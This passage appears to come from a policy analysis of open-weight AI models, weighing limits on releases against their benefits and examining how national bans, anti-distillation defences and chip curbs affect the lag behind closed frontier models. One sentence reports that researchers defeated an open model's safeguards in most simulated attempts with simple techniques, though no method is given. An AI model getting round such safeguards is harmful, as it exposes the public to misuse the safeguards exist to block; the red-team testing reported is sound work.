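One reason for limits is that a developer can't take back published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards, which are often weak to begin with. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards on. If attack is also much faster than defence, as Amodei fears for biology, giving attackers and defenders the same model favours the attackers. In that case, testing before release is the last chance to prevent the harm.

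Open weights also have benefits that a closed service can't easily provide. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. Researchers can examine and change the model's internals, which some safety research requires. A business can build on a model without worrying that the developer will alter or withdraw it. Competition between suppliers also keeps prices down. The industry letter adds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find weaknesses a single company would miss.

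Strict enforcement would also be difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors could focus on enriched uranium. AI has no material that is as easy to control, especially once a model fits on a home computer.

Both sides have commercial interests. Closed developers would gain from limits on cheaper rivals, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies. Many supporters of the industry letter benefit from free models because they sell chips, hosting or software. Evidence has to settle whether open models help attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology.

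### How national measures affect the lag

A ban in one country can leave the lag unchanged everywhere else. Amodei makes this point about a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, since criminals are unlikely to be among the businesses that comply. Sacks warned more broadly when Kimi K3 launched that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Limits on American closed models could also speed up the adoption of Chinese ones. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), a group of US senators complained that the administration's unpredictable controls had that effect.

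A ban on American open releases would not have changed the 93-day lag that Raschka found in December, because the leading open-weight model was Chinese. Without any Chinese models, the lag would have been at most 84 days longer, since Amazon's Ergo was already available. Even that increase assumes nobody had kept a copy of Kimi.

Measures that make it harder to build a new model have a better chance of lengthening the lag. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that new defences cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic admits these defences cost it revenue and can disrupt legitimate users. It wants other providers to adopt similar ones so that distillers don't switch to another service.

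There are early signs of an effect. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that anti-distillation measures helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all overseas computing.

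The lag grows between releases, so a longer interval raises the average lag even if each new model arrives as close to the frontier as before. A developer that is two months behind at each release is five months behind on average if it releases every six months, and eight months behind if it releases every twelve. In the equipment example, three more months of lag would cut agencies' exposure at the one-year stage from six months to three. The gain would disappear if another open-weight developer released a comparable model in the meantime. Z.ai itself released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says that a new design lets it match models three to four times its size.
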